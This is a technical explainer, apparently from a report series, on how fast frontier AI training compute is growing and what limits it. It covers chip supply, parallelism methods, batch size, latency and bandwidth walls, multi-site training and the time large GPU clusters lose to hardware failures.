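| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²⁷ |

The compute record rose about 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to Astra. Astra used about half the compute that fourfold annual growth would have produced, and about an eighth of what fivefold growth would have produced.

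This suggests a slowdown, but the evidence is weak. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so a larger model from Anthropic, or from another company that publishes no details, could be missing. The estimates are also rough. Our World in Data explains that Epoch AI's "confident" figures can be off by a factor of three in either direction, its "likely" figures by a factor of ten and its "speculative" figures by a factor of 31. If Astra's figure is too low by a factor of two, the model is still on the fourfold trend.

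### Why longer training runs cannot continue

Training compute depends on the number of chips, the speed of each, the training time and utilisation. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor had grown since 2018 for models that ranked among the ten largest when they were released.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth from the first three |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 41% |
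| Training time | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 27% |
| Utilisation | about 1.1 times | left out |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 times | |

The first three factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the direct measurement, because many models have figures for only some of the factors. Epoch AI left utilisation out of the shares because it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

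Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth. Using more chips and training for longer both cost money, since a developer pays for chip-hours whether it buys the chips or rents them. Training compute has grown faster than the speed of the supercomputers because training runs have become longer and utilisation has improved. The supercomputers' speed grew 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying that by 1.53 for longer runs and 1.1 for better utilisation gives 4.2, almost exactly the annual growth in training compute.

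Longer runs eventually stop being worthwhile because technology keeps improving while they are under way. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older chips and training methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T is worth

T × e^(−g × T)

which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold. Together that is 4.05-fold, so g is ln 4.05, or 1.4 a year, and the best length is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in both rates gives a range from 6 to 14 months.

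Training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. The model behind this limit assumes that a run keeps the hardware it began with, so a developer that can switch to better chips partway through has less reason to stop early. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best training length, to under six months if progress were sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range.

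Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, unless another factor speeds up. To keep the 4.2-fold rate, developers would have to increase the number of chips about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold.

### How fast chip sales are growing in 2026

The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and NVIDIA's new H100 supplied most of it. Since 2024 growth has been about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year covered the period since 2022, so it included both the 2023 surge and the slower growth that followed.

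There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a gap between chip generations, because NVIDIA had recorded no revenue from its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

Google's TPUs show both sources of growth in a single quarter. Broadcom shipped TPUs with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. It shipped 65 percent more chips, and a shift to more powerful models made the average chip about 21 percent faster.

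The capital spending of the largest cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year. If each dollar also buys 49 percent more performance each year, as it did on average from 2023 to 2025, computing power grows 1.7 × 1.49, or 2.5-fold, a year, which fits the overall rate. On these figures, spending accounts for 57 percent of the growth. If performance per dollar stopped improving in 2026, growth in sales of computing power would fall towards 1.7-fold a year until buyers moved to better chips.

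### How one company can outgrow the world's supply

Until recently, the largest clusters took a fairly steady share of the world's chips. The installed computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, while the combined speed of the chips in the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. Training compute outgrew supply mainly because the runs lasted longer.

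Leading developers are now growing by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about fourfold growth a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI's share was still only 10 to 15 percent of the chips in operation, and the five developers with the most computing power together probably had less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other work.

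A company can gain a larger share of existing computing power without anyone making another chip. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Some of that increase went to higher prices rather than more computation, since the hourly price of renting a GPU had already risen about 30 percent by May.

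How long this can last depends on a company's starting share, s, and on how much faster it grows than the world. If its computing power multiplies by a each year and the world's by b, it would own or rent every chip after

years = ln(1/s) / ln(a/b)

The table applies the formula to a group of companies growing fourfold a year.

| Starting share | World grows 3 times a year | World grows 2.5 times a year |
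|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 45% | 2.8 years | 1.7 years |

OpenAI and Anthropic together held a share close to 20 percent at the end of 2025, and the top five plausibly held 45 percent. Growth would have to slow before either group reached 100 percent, because other buyers also need chips and would outbid them for some.

The computing power used for a single training run has more room to grow than the company's total. If Astra's 100,000 GPUs were Blackwell chips, they had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. That would be 15 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and between 1 and 2 percent of the world's total. OpenAI could give its next run several times as many chips without acquiring more, but it would have to take them from research and from paying users, whose fees help pay for the chips.

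Once developers can no longer raise their share of the world's chips, their computing power can keep growing fourfold a year only if the total supply does too. With price-performance improving 49 percent a year, the industry would have to increase its spending about 2.7-fold every year.

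## How many GPUs can work on one training run?

Several million H100s could probably work efficiently on one three-month training run, far more than the roughly 100,000 GPUs used to train GPT-6 Astra. In a much larger cluster, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data, and eventually adding chips would not shorten the run at all. These limits come from a theoretical forecast published in 2024. Later measurements suggest the true limits are higher, mainly because a model can probably learn from more text at once than the forecast assumed.

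### Four ways to divide the work

Training consists of steps that have to happen in order. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. This forward pass goes through the layers in sequence. A backward pass then goes through them in reverse and calculates the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error. The software uses the gradients to adjust the weights, and the next step can't start until the weights have been adjusted.

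Developers can divide a step among GPUs in four ways.

| Method | What each GPU or group of GPUs holds | What they exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and part of the batch | Gradients for every weight | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each weight matrix | Partial sums for every token | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The results for every token | Wherever one group's layers end |
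| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts" | The results for every token | In every layer that has experts |

In data parallelism, the copies of the model add up their gradients so that they all make the same change to their weights. In an efficient exchange, each copy receives about two numbers per weight, however many copies there are.

The earlier example of two chips sharing one multiplication is tensor parallelism. This method needs the most frequent exchanges, so developers usually keep it within a group of GPUs joined by NVLink. Si, Balaji and colleagues at Meta (2025) report in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* that GPUs often have to wait for these exchanges. Data parallelism also moves large amounts of data, but mostly while the GPUs are calculating.

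Pipeline parallelism needs little communication but can leave GPUs idle. If a batch moves through eight groups of layers in one piece, seven groups are always idle. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. With P groups and m microbatches, each group is idle for (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m) of the time. With eight groups, that is 47 percent for 8 microbatches and 10 percent for 64. A newer schedule removes the idle time by filling it with calculations that no other group is waiting for. It needs about twice the memory and at least 2P − 1 microbatches.

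Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many sets of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses one or a few of them for each token.

Large runs combine these methods. The developers of Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, used 64 copies of the model, split each copy into 8 groups of layers, and split each layer's matrices among 8 GPUs, for 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Combining methods reduces traffic because the number of GPUs is the product of the three factors, while the traffic is closer to their sum. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that when a very large cluster grows sixteenfold, it should use twice as many copies, twice as many groups of layers and four times as many slices per matrix.

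### Smaller pieces need more data per calculation

If a developer doubles the number of copies of a model but keeps the same batch size, each copy does half as much arithmetic per step. Each copy still receives about two numbers per weight, so the data moved per calculation doubles.

The same thing happens between a GPU and its own memory. Multiplying two square matrices d numbers wide takes d³ multiply-adds and moves 3d² numbers, since the chip reads two matrices and writes one. That is d/3 multiply-adds per number moved. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 299 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one number, so the matrices must be at least three times that, or about 896, numbers wide to keep the cores busy. Matrices half as wide need an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so the cores would be idle at least half the time.

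Developers can keep the pieces large in a bigger cluster by making the model's layers wider or by putting more tokens in each batch. Adding layers doesn't help, because it gives the model more matrices without making any of them larger.

### The critical batch size

A larger batch makes training faster only up to a point. The gradients from one batch are an estimate of how the weights should change to improve the model's predictions on all text. A larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, much as a larger sample improves an opinion poll. Once the estimate is accurate enough, enlarging the batch further adds little. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI called this point the critical batch size.

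Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use two formulas that follow from the OpenAI work. For a batch of size B and a critical batch size B_crit, reaching a given quality takes

text = minimum text × (1 + B / B_crit)

steps = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit / B)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum amount of text and twice the minimum number of steps. Quadrupling the batch size from there multiplies the text, and therefore the computation, by 2.5, but reduces the number of steps by only 37.5 percent.

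Larger models need more text, so they need more steps unless the batch can grow as fast. The Chinchilla rule, published by DeepMind researchers in 2022, says that training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per weight. Under this rule, a run with 100 times as much compute trains a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as much text.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with training compute to the power 1/6. They reason that a better model makes fewer avoidable errors, so it takes more text to learn how to correct the rest. With 100 times the compute, the batch would be only 2.2 times as large, and the run would need 4.6 times as many steps.

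The Chinese company DeepSeek had found a power of about 1/3, which swaps the two figures, giving a batch 4.6 times as large and 2.2 times as many steps. But DeepSeek trained many of its models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Bergsma and colleagues also treat DeepSeek's result as an estimate of a different quantity, the batch size that gives the best model for a fixed amount of text.

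### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these ideas to forecast how large a training run could get. Testing this directly would take millions of GPUs, so they built a mathematical model. It covers only the matrix multiplications, and it assumes that GPUs never fail and that they can calculate and exchange data at the same time. Each of these assumptions makes large runs look easier than they would be.

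The absolute limit comes from delays. A matrix multiplication takes a few microseconds however small it is. The researchers measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds on NVIDIA's A100. Sending the result to other GPUs takes microseconds more, and they put the total at 9. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each with two multiplications in sequence, and has to go through them forwards and backwards. With batches of 4 million tokens and three months to finish, the limit follows in five lines:

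- time per step = 100 × 2 × 2 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds
- steps in three months = 7.8 million seconds / 0.0036 seconds ≈ 2.2 billion
- tokens = 2.2 billion × 4 million ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁵
- weights = tokens / 20 ≈ 430 trillion
- training compute = 6 × weights × tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP

The 6 in the last line is the number of operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Under these assumptions, no cluster could finish a larger run in three months, even with unlimited chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the latency wall.

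The limit is lower if the GPUs must be kept busy. The most finely divided pipeline gives each of the 100 layers its own group of GPUs, and it needs about 200 microbatches per step to avoid idle time. Each microbatch takes six multiplications, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A step therefore takes at least 200 × 6 × 9 microseconds, or 10.8 milliseconds, three times as long as before. The cluster can do only a third as many steps, enough to train a model with a third of the weights on a third of the text. The largest efficient run therefore uses a ninth as much computation, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which the researchers round to 3 × 10³⁰.

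Both limits depend on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers would therefore allow four times as much compute. The calculation keeps both fixed, although larger models usually have more layers. The researchers justify this because batch size and layer count probably grow at similar rates, so their ratio changes little. Their evidence for how the number of layers grows was weak, because few studies have compared deep, narrow models with shallow, wide ones.

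Epoch AI got a similar range, 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, from different assumptions. It assumed four multiplications per layer and longer delays, but also allowed much larger batches and up to nine months of training.

### Bandwidth runs out first

The links between servers become too slow long before a run reaches the latency limit. A GPU can hide a data transfer by calculating during it, but only if it has enough arithmetic to do. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, an eight-GPU H100 server needs pieces of work that last about 104 microseconds to hide its transfers, 11.6 times the 9-microsecond delay. The limit on a run's size is inversely proportional to the square of this time, so the links lower it by a factor of about 134, to roughly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

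Their full simulation gave the same figure. For each size of run, a program tried every way of dividing the work and picked the fastest. The researchers counted a run as inefficient once utilisation fell below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain.

Faster chips don't necessarily raise this limit. The simulation gave 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the older A100, slightly more than for the H100. An H100 server does arithmetic about three times as fast as an A100 server, but its network is only twice as fast, so it needs larger pieces of work to stay busy.

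A cluster can grow past the bandwidth limit if its GPUs run at lower utilisation. Each new GPU adds its own network connection, so total bandwidth still grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation would be inversely proportional to the cube root or the fourth root of the number of GPUs. With the fourth root, sixteen times as many GPUs would each work half as efficiently, so training would be eight times as fast. At the latency wall, the same increase would not speed up training.

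The latency wall is a case of Amdahl's law, in which the serial part is the number of steps times the minimum time per step. Under the assumptions above, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 14 million steps, each lasting at least 3.6 milliseconds. No number of GPUs could finish it in less than 14 hours, but that limit hardly matters for a run of three months.

Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people use larger machines for larger problems, but here a larger problem also has a longer serial part. With 100 times Astra's compute, the minimum rises to 140 hours, and with about 24,000 times, it reaches the full three months.

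### Faster links and larger clusters

Since the forecast, NVIDIA has extended its fast links from 8 GPUs to racks of 72. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth formula treats each server as one large chip, and the limit it gives rises with the square of the number of GPUs per server. Going from 8 to 72 would raise the limit 81-fold, to about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if the chips stayed the same.

This is probably too optimistic. The simulations also covered several improvements to an H100 cluster, including NVLink-speed connections between all GPUs.

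| Change to the cluster | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |

Running every connection between GPUs at NVLink speed raised the limit only twentyfold, so the limit for clusters built from racks of 72 H100-like chips should be between 2 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A much larger gain would also require shorter delays, and delays have improved more slowly than any other measure of GPU performance since 2017, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

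Recent measurements confirm that network delays hardly matter yet. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) recorded the exchanges between GPUs in real training runs and calculated how long each step would take on other networks. The largest case was Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion weights, on 4,096 GPUs in 72-GPU racks. Each step took about 11 seconds, thousands of times longer than the 3.6-millisecond minimum. Delays of 1 to 50 microseconds, the normal range for such networks, barely changed the step time.

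Bandwidth mattered more, but only for some models. Slower links had almost no effect on Grok-1. For Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, going from 100 to 200 gigabits per second roughly halved the time per step. Going from 800 to 1,600 nearly doubled the cost of the network and saved little time. Bonato and colleagues kept chip speed fixed, so faster chips might benefit more from the extra bandwidth.

Their data also show one way the latency wall could be closer than the forecast says. The forecast counts 400 delays per step, but once delays were long, the length of a Grok-1 step depended on about 22,500 messages sent one after another. One cause is that GPUs commonly pass data around a ring, each waiting for the one before it. In a ring of 1,024 servers, data takes 1,023 hops to reach them all. Recursive doubling, in which the number of servers that hold the data doubles each round, needs only 10 rounds.

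Meta adopted recursive doubling and similar methods for its Llama 4 models. Si and colleagues describe a network that joins more than 100,000 GPUs in several nearby buildings. A message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack as to reach a GPU in the same rack, 15 times as long to reach another zone of the building, and 30 times as long to reach another building. NVIDIA's standard software added to these delays by copying data into temporary buffers before and after sending it. Meta's version sends data directly from one GPU's memory to another's, and it shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12 percent.

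Delays can also slow much smaller clusters when the software sends many small messages. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes this problem in training Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, on a Swiss supercomputer. The engineers merged small messages into fewer, larger ones and made other improvements. Training on 4,096 GPUs then ran at about 80 percent of the speed it would have reached if speed had grown in proportion to the number of GPUs.

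### Batches can probably be larger than the forecast assumed

Batch size affects the limits more than any of these hardware changes do. Epoch AI reran the 2024 forecast with a formula from Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, who had found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. For models trained by the Chinchilla rule, this means the critical batch size grows with compute to the power 0.235.

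| Growth of batch size with compute | Batch at 100 times the compute | Steps at 100 times the compute | Largest efficient run on H100s (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 1/6 (main forecast) | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Power 0.235 (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.0 times | 3.4 times | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Power 0.33 (DeepSeek) | 4.6 times | 2.2 times | 3 × 10³³ |

Evidence for the middle row has since become stronger. Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, trained hundreds of models and found that the critical batch size depended on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. It grew in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power of 0.46. Zhang and colleagues had found almost the same relationship, even though the two groups used different data, model designs and training methods.

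In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size, the largest batch that does no harm, changes during training. They took saved versions of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and trained each a little further with batches of various sizes. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. They then trained the smaller model, doubling the batch size twice along the way. This run took 43 percent fewer steps than the original, and the model ended up slightly better.

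It is unclear whether this levelling off fits the steady growth that the other two groups found. A batch size limit of 17 million tokens would still be about four times the 4 million used in the latency calculation, and would make both latency limits about 18 times higher. Merrill and colleagues also found that the usual indirect method of estimating the critical batch size, based on how much the gradients vary, gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

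*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) studies the batch size that gives the best model for a fixed amount of text. In its fit, this batch size grows with the number of tokens raised to the power 0.57, while the earlier estimates it compares have exponents from 0.38 to 0.69. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of Astra's size would use about 56 trillion tokens. For that run, Schaipp's formula gives a batch of 40 million tokens, and the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 50 million. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, but they are in line with the 60 million tokens per batch that OpenAI reportedly used at the end of GPT-4's training.

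The main forecast was therefore probably too pessimistic about batch size. The 3 × 10³⁰ in the middle row is a better estimate for the same hardware if a relationship measured on models with a few billion weights also holds for models with trillions.

### Sparse models

Mixture-of-experts models are "sparse", meaning they use only some of their weights for each token. This saves arithmetic but divides the batch further. If a router spreads 4 million tokens evenly over 64 experts, each expert gets only 62,500. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, sparsity therefore lowers the limit unless it also allows larger batches. A model with 64 experts would need a batch more than eight times as large to raise the limit. In their simulation of training on H100s, the limit for sparse models was 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, somewhat higher than for ordinary ones. They assumed that each token goes to a single expert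 and that all experts are equally busy, which real models don't always achieve.

Communication between experts can be a problem on older networks. *X-MoE* (2025), which describes a system for training sparse models, measured the delay on the Frontier supercomputer. It stayed about the same from 32 to 256 GPUs, then rose sharply. According to the paper, this may be because a rack holds 256 GPUs, and messages between racks compete with traffic from other users' jobs. The system therefore never spreads a layer's experts over more than 256 GPUs. Grok-1's insensitivity to bandwidth suggests that the problem is much smaller on a newer network.

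### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough electricity in one place may want to train a model in several places at once. Data parallelism suits this best because the sites need to exchange gradients only once per step. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023.

Epoch AI calculated the limits for an extreme case, a fibre-optic loop of 11,000 kilometres linking data centres across the United States. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and data must go around twice in each training step, so a step takes at least 110 milliseconds. That allows about 240 million steps in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, the largest possible run is about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

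This result depends heavily on the batch size and the length of the run. The limit falls to about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the earlier calculation's batch size of 4 million tokens and run length of three months. Large batches therefore matter even more for distant sites than for a single site.

Bandwidth is a tighter limit than distance, though companies can raise it by buying more switches and fibre. A model with 16 trillion weights has 16 terabytes of gradients at 8 bits each. Sending them around the loop twice through one large network switch, at 51.2 terabits per second, would take about 5 seconds per step and limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second to be possible by 2030, which would allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

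The other forms of parallelism can't be used over such distances. Bonato and colleagues calculated that a delay of 1 millisecond on every message between servers, the time light takes to cross 200 kilometres of fibre, would lengthen Grok-1's steps from 11 to 31 seconds. Each site therefore needs enough GPUs to hold at least one complete copy of the model.

### Reinforcement learning

The forecast covers pre-training, in which every GPU works on the same step. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Copies of the model can make attempts without communicating with each other. They need new weights only occasionally, and sending a trillion 8-bit weights over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes about 20 seconds.

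If a training run uses most of its computation to generate attempts, the limits above apply to only a small part of it. To train AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much computation to generate games as to adjust the network. At that ratio, a run's total compute could be about 100 times that of its tightly synchronised part.

However, reinforcement learning has its own serial limit, because a language model writes each attempt one token at a time. At 161 tokens per second, the speed per user in the lightly loaded test of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, an attempt a million tokens long takes 1.7 hours. If each training round had to wait for such attempts to finish, three months would allow only about 1,250 rounds. More GPUs would allow more attempts per round but not more rounds. Developers can partly avoid the wait by letting copies of the model continue their attempts with slightly outdated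 weights.

### How far are today's runs from the limits?

GPT-6 Astra's training compute of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about a twentieth of the lowest limit. The record for training compute has grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2020, and growth could slow to about 2.7-fold a year once developers stop lengthening their training runs. The table shows when the record would reach each limit at these two rates.

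| Limit for a three-month run | FLOP | Multiple of Astra | At 3.6 times a year | At 2.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient training on H100s, main forecast | 2 × 10²⁸ | 21 | Early 2029 | Late 2029 |
| The same with NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 430 | Mid-2031 | Late 2032 |
| Main forecast with faster growth in batch size | 3 × 10³⁰ | 3,200 | Early 2033 | Late 2034 |
| Latency wall with batches of 4 million tokens | 2 × 10³¹ | 21,000 | Mid-2034 | Late 2036 |

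In 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the first limit in about three years. The largest known run at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even with fivefold growth each year, reaching the limit would have taken nearly four years.

At 40 percent utilisation, a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 6.5 million H100s, nearly four times the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would take about a billion H100s. Developers would have to secure the chips, electricity and money for such clusters before the faster growth in batch size could make much difference.

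## How much computing time do large clusters lose to failures?

Training runs on roughly 10,000 to 30,000 GPUs lose between 3 and 10 percent of their time to failures. At 100,000 GPUs, they would lose more than half if every failure stopped the whole run. Meta estimates that it can cut the loss to about 20 percent by keeping most of the cluster running after a failure. Failures don't set a hard limit on cluster size, but the share of time lost rises steeply as clusters grow unless recovery also gets faster.

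### Why one broken chip stops the whole run

Each training step needs every GPU, so when one fails, all the others are left waiting for its results. The standard communication software also uses a fixed list of GPUs and can't simply drop one. Operators therefore stop the job, replace the broken machine and restart everything from the last saved copy. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes having to do this while training a 65-billion-weight model on only 480 GPUs, with hardware problems almost every week.

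Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts:

time between failures = GPU-hours per failure / number of GPUs

Meta's training of Llama 3 is the usual baseline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Across 16,384 H100s, that averages one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours. About 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that faulty GPUs, including their NVLink connections, caused 30.1 percent and high-bandwidth memory caused 17.2 percent.

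At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes, and a million would have one every 3 minutes. Actual rates vary widely, even within Meta. The 7.9 hours in the table comes from *TrainMover* (2024), and the last two rows come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

| Meta's training jobs | Time between failures | GPU-hours per failure |
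|---|---|---|
| 1,024 GPUs | 7.9 hours | 8,000 |
| 16,384 GPUs (Llama 3) | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| About 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| About 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

The 32,000-GPU job was more reliable per chip than the Llama 3 run, partly because Meta had become quicker to remove faulty GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits, once the top cause of interruptions, fell to 7 percent of the total, and high-bandwidth memory became the top cause, at 23 percent. At that job's failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would run for about 50 minutes between failures, so a failure every 18 minutes is nearly three times the rate that the cluster's size alone would explain. One possible reason is that hardware tends to fail more often in its first months.

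### How often to save

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the other numbers that training needs to continue, and the position in the training data. Saving takes time, but so does repeating the work done since the last save. If each save pauses training for c minutes, saves are t minutes apart and failures M minutes apart, then the time lost is roughly

lost share = c/t + t/(2M)

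The second term has a 2 in it because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal. That gives the formula John Young published in 1974:

best interval = √(2 × c × M)

With this interval, the share of computing time lost is √(2c/M). If each save takes one minute, the best interval for Llama 3's cluster is about 19 minutes and the loss is about 10 percent. At 100,000 GPUs, the best interval falls to 8 minutes and the loss rises to 26 percent.

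Clusters lose much less time to failures when they save checkpoints faster. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that Meta's storage, which could take in 2 terabytes per second, could save a Llama 3 checkpoint in about 2.5 seconds. It also estimates that saving to the memory of other GPUs would take about 0.32 seconds, even with four copies. The table shows the results of Young's formula for all three speeds, assuming one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours.

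| Time to save | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10% | 26% | over 80% |
| 2.5 seconds | 2.1% | 5.3% | 17% |
| 0.32 seconds | 0.8% | 1.9% | 6% |

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, already saves its training progress at every step. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how each machine sends a copy of its progress to another machine's memory while the network is otherwise idle. This slowed training by less than 0.9 percent, whereas pausing to write a conventional checkpoint at every step would have slowed it by more than half.

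### Restarts cost more than saves

These figures exclude the time spent restarting. The share of time lost to restarts is the length of one restart divided by the time between failures, so it grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, while the share lost to saving grows only with the square root of that number. Ten-minute restarts would have taken up about 5 percent of Llama 3's training time. With a failure every 18 minutes, they would take up 56 percent.

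Meta measured a restart time of ten minutes with 98,000 GPUs, after considerable work to shorten it. Setting up the connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds at that scale, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, while a normal step takes about 20 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that restarts would leave only 44 percent of the time for training. That figure is slightly too high because it doesn't subtract the time spent repeating lost work.

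Spare machines shorten the wait for replacements after a failure. Meta keeps a few in reserve because requesting a new set of machines from its scheduler could take up to five minutes. ByteDance installs software on its spares and checks their health in advance. For a job on 1,024 machines, four spares are enough in 99 percent of cases. In tests with over 16,000 GPUs, using these spares made recovery about 11 times as fast as requeuing the whole job. Epoch AI calculates that a million-GPU cluster would need only about 480 spare servers, less than half a percent of the total, if each broken server took a day to replace.

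Finding the broken machine can take longer than replacing it, so ByteDance often doesn't try to identify it exactly. If a job hangs and the software can narrow the fault down only to a group of eight machines, ByteDance removes all eight, though usually just one or two are faulty. Engineers' changes to code and data caused another 17 percent of the incidents on its training platform. ByteDance holds less urgent changes until the next failure, so that the restart needed for recovery also applies the changes.

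With these methods, Wan and colleagues report up to 97 percent useful time, meaning the share of elapsed time in which training moves forward, over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Meta reached 95 to 97 percent on 32,000 GPUs, up from somewhat over 90 percent for Llama 3. ByteDance's job had only about two incidents a day and Meta's had nine, so Meta's result is the more impressive of the two. (Useful time is separate from the low utilisation that Dan Fu described, which concerns how fast the chips run while they are training.)

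### Training on without the missing GPUs

Meta concluded that stopping the whole training run for each failure was no longer workable above 32,000 GPUs. Its newer system builds on data parallelism, in which each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, and the others continue with a slightly smaller batch.

The model has kept changing during the repair, so the repaired group then has to catch up. It downloads the current weights from a healthy group during a training step and contributes a gradient of zero at the end of that step. Every group then applies the same update, so all the copies of the model match again, and the other groups don't have to wait for the repaired group to redo the steps it missed.

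Meta tried this once at full scale, with 12 groups of 8,192 H100s in four buildings. When engineers deliberately shut down one group, the rest stalled for about three minutes and then trained at full speed per GPU. They stalled for another 100 seconds when the group came back. Two software faults caused 90 seconds of this delay. Meta puts the total stall at about three minutes, which appears to assume that its fixes for those faults work. A three-minute stall would raise useful time from 44 to 80 percent, while the measured stalls would raise it to about 72 percent.

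A changing batch size could also harm the model. Meta tested this on models with 3 billion active weights, using 256 GPUs and removing up to three groups of them at a time. Progress fluctuated for a while, but the finished models were about as good as those trained without failures. It is uncertain whether this holds for a model a thousand times larger, and few companies could afford to run the comparison. Google uses a similar approach and has said that its Gemini training continues on fewer chips after a local failure.

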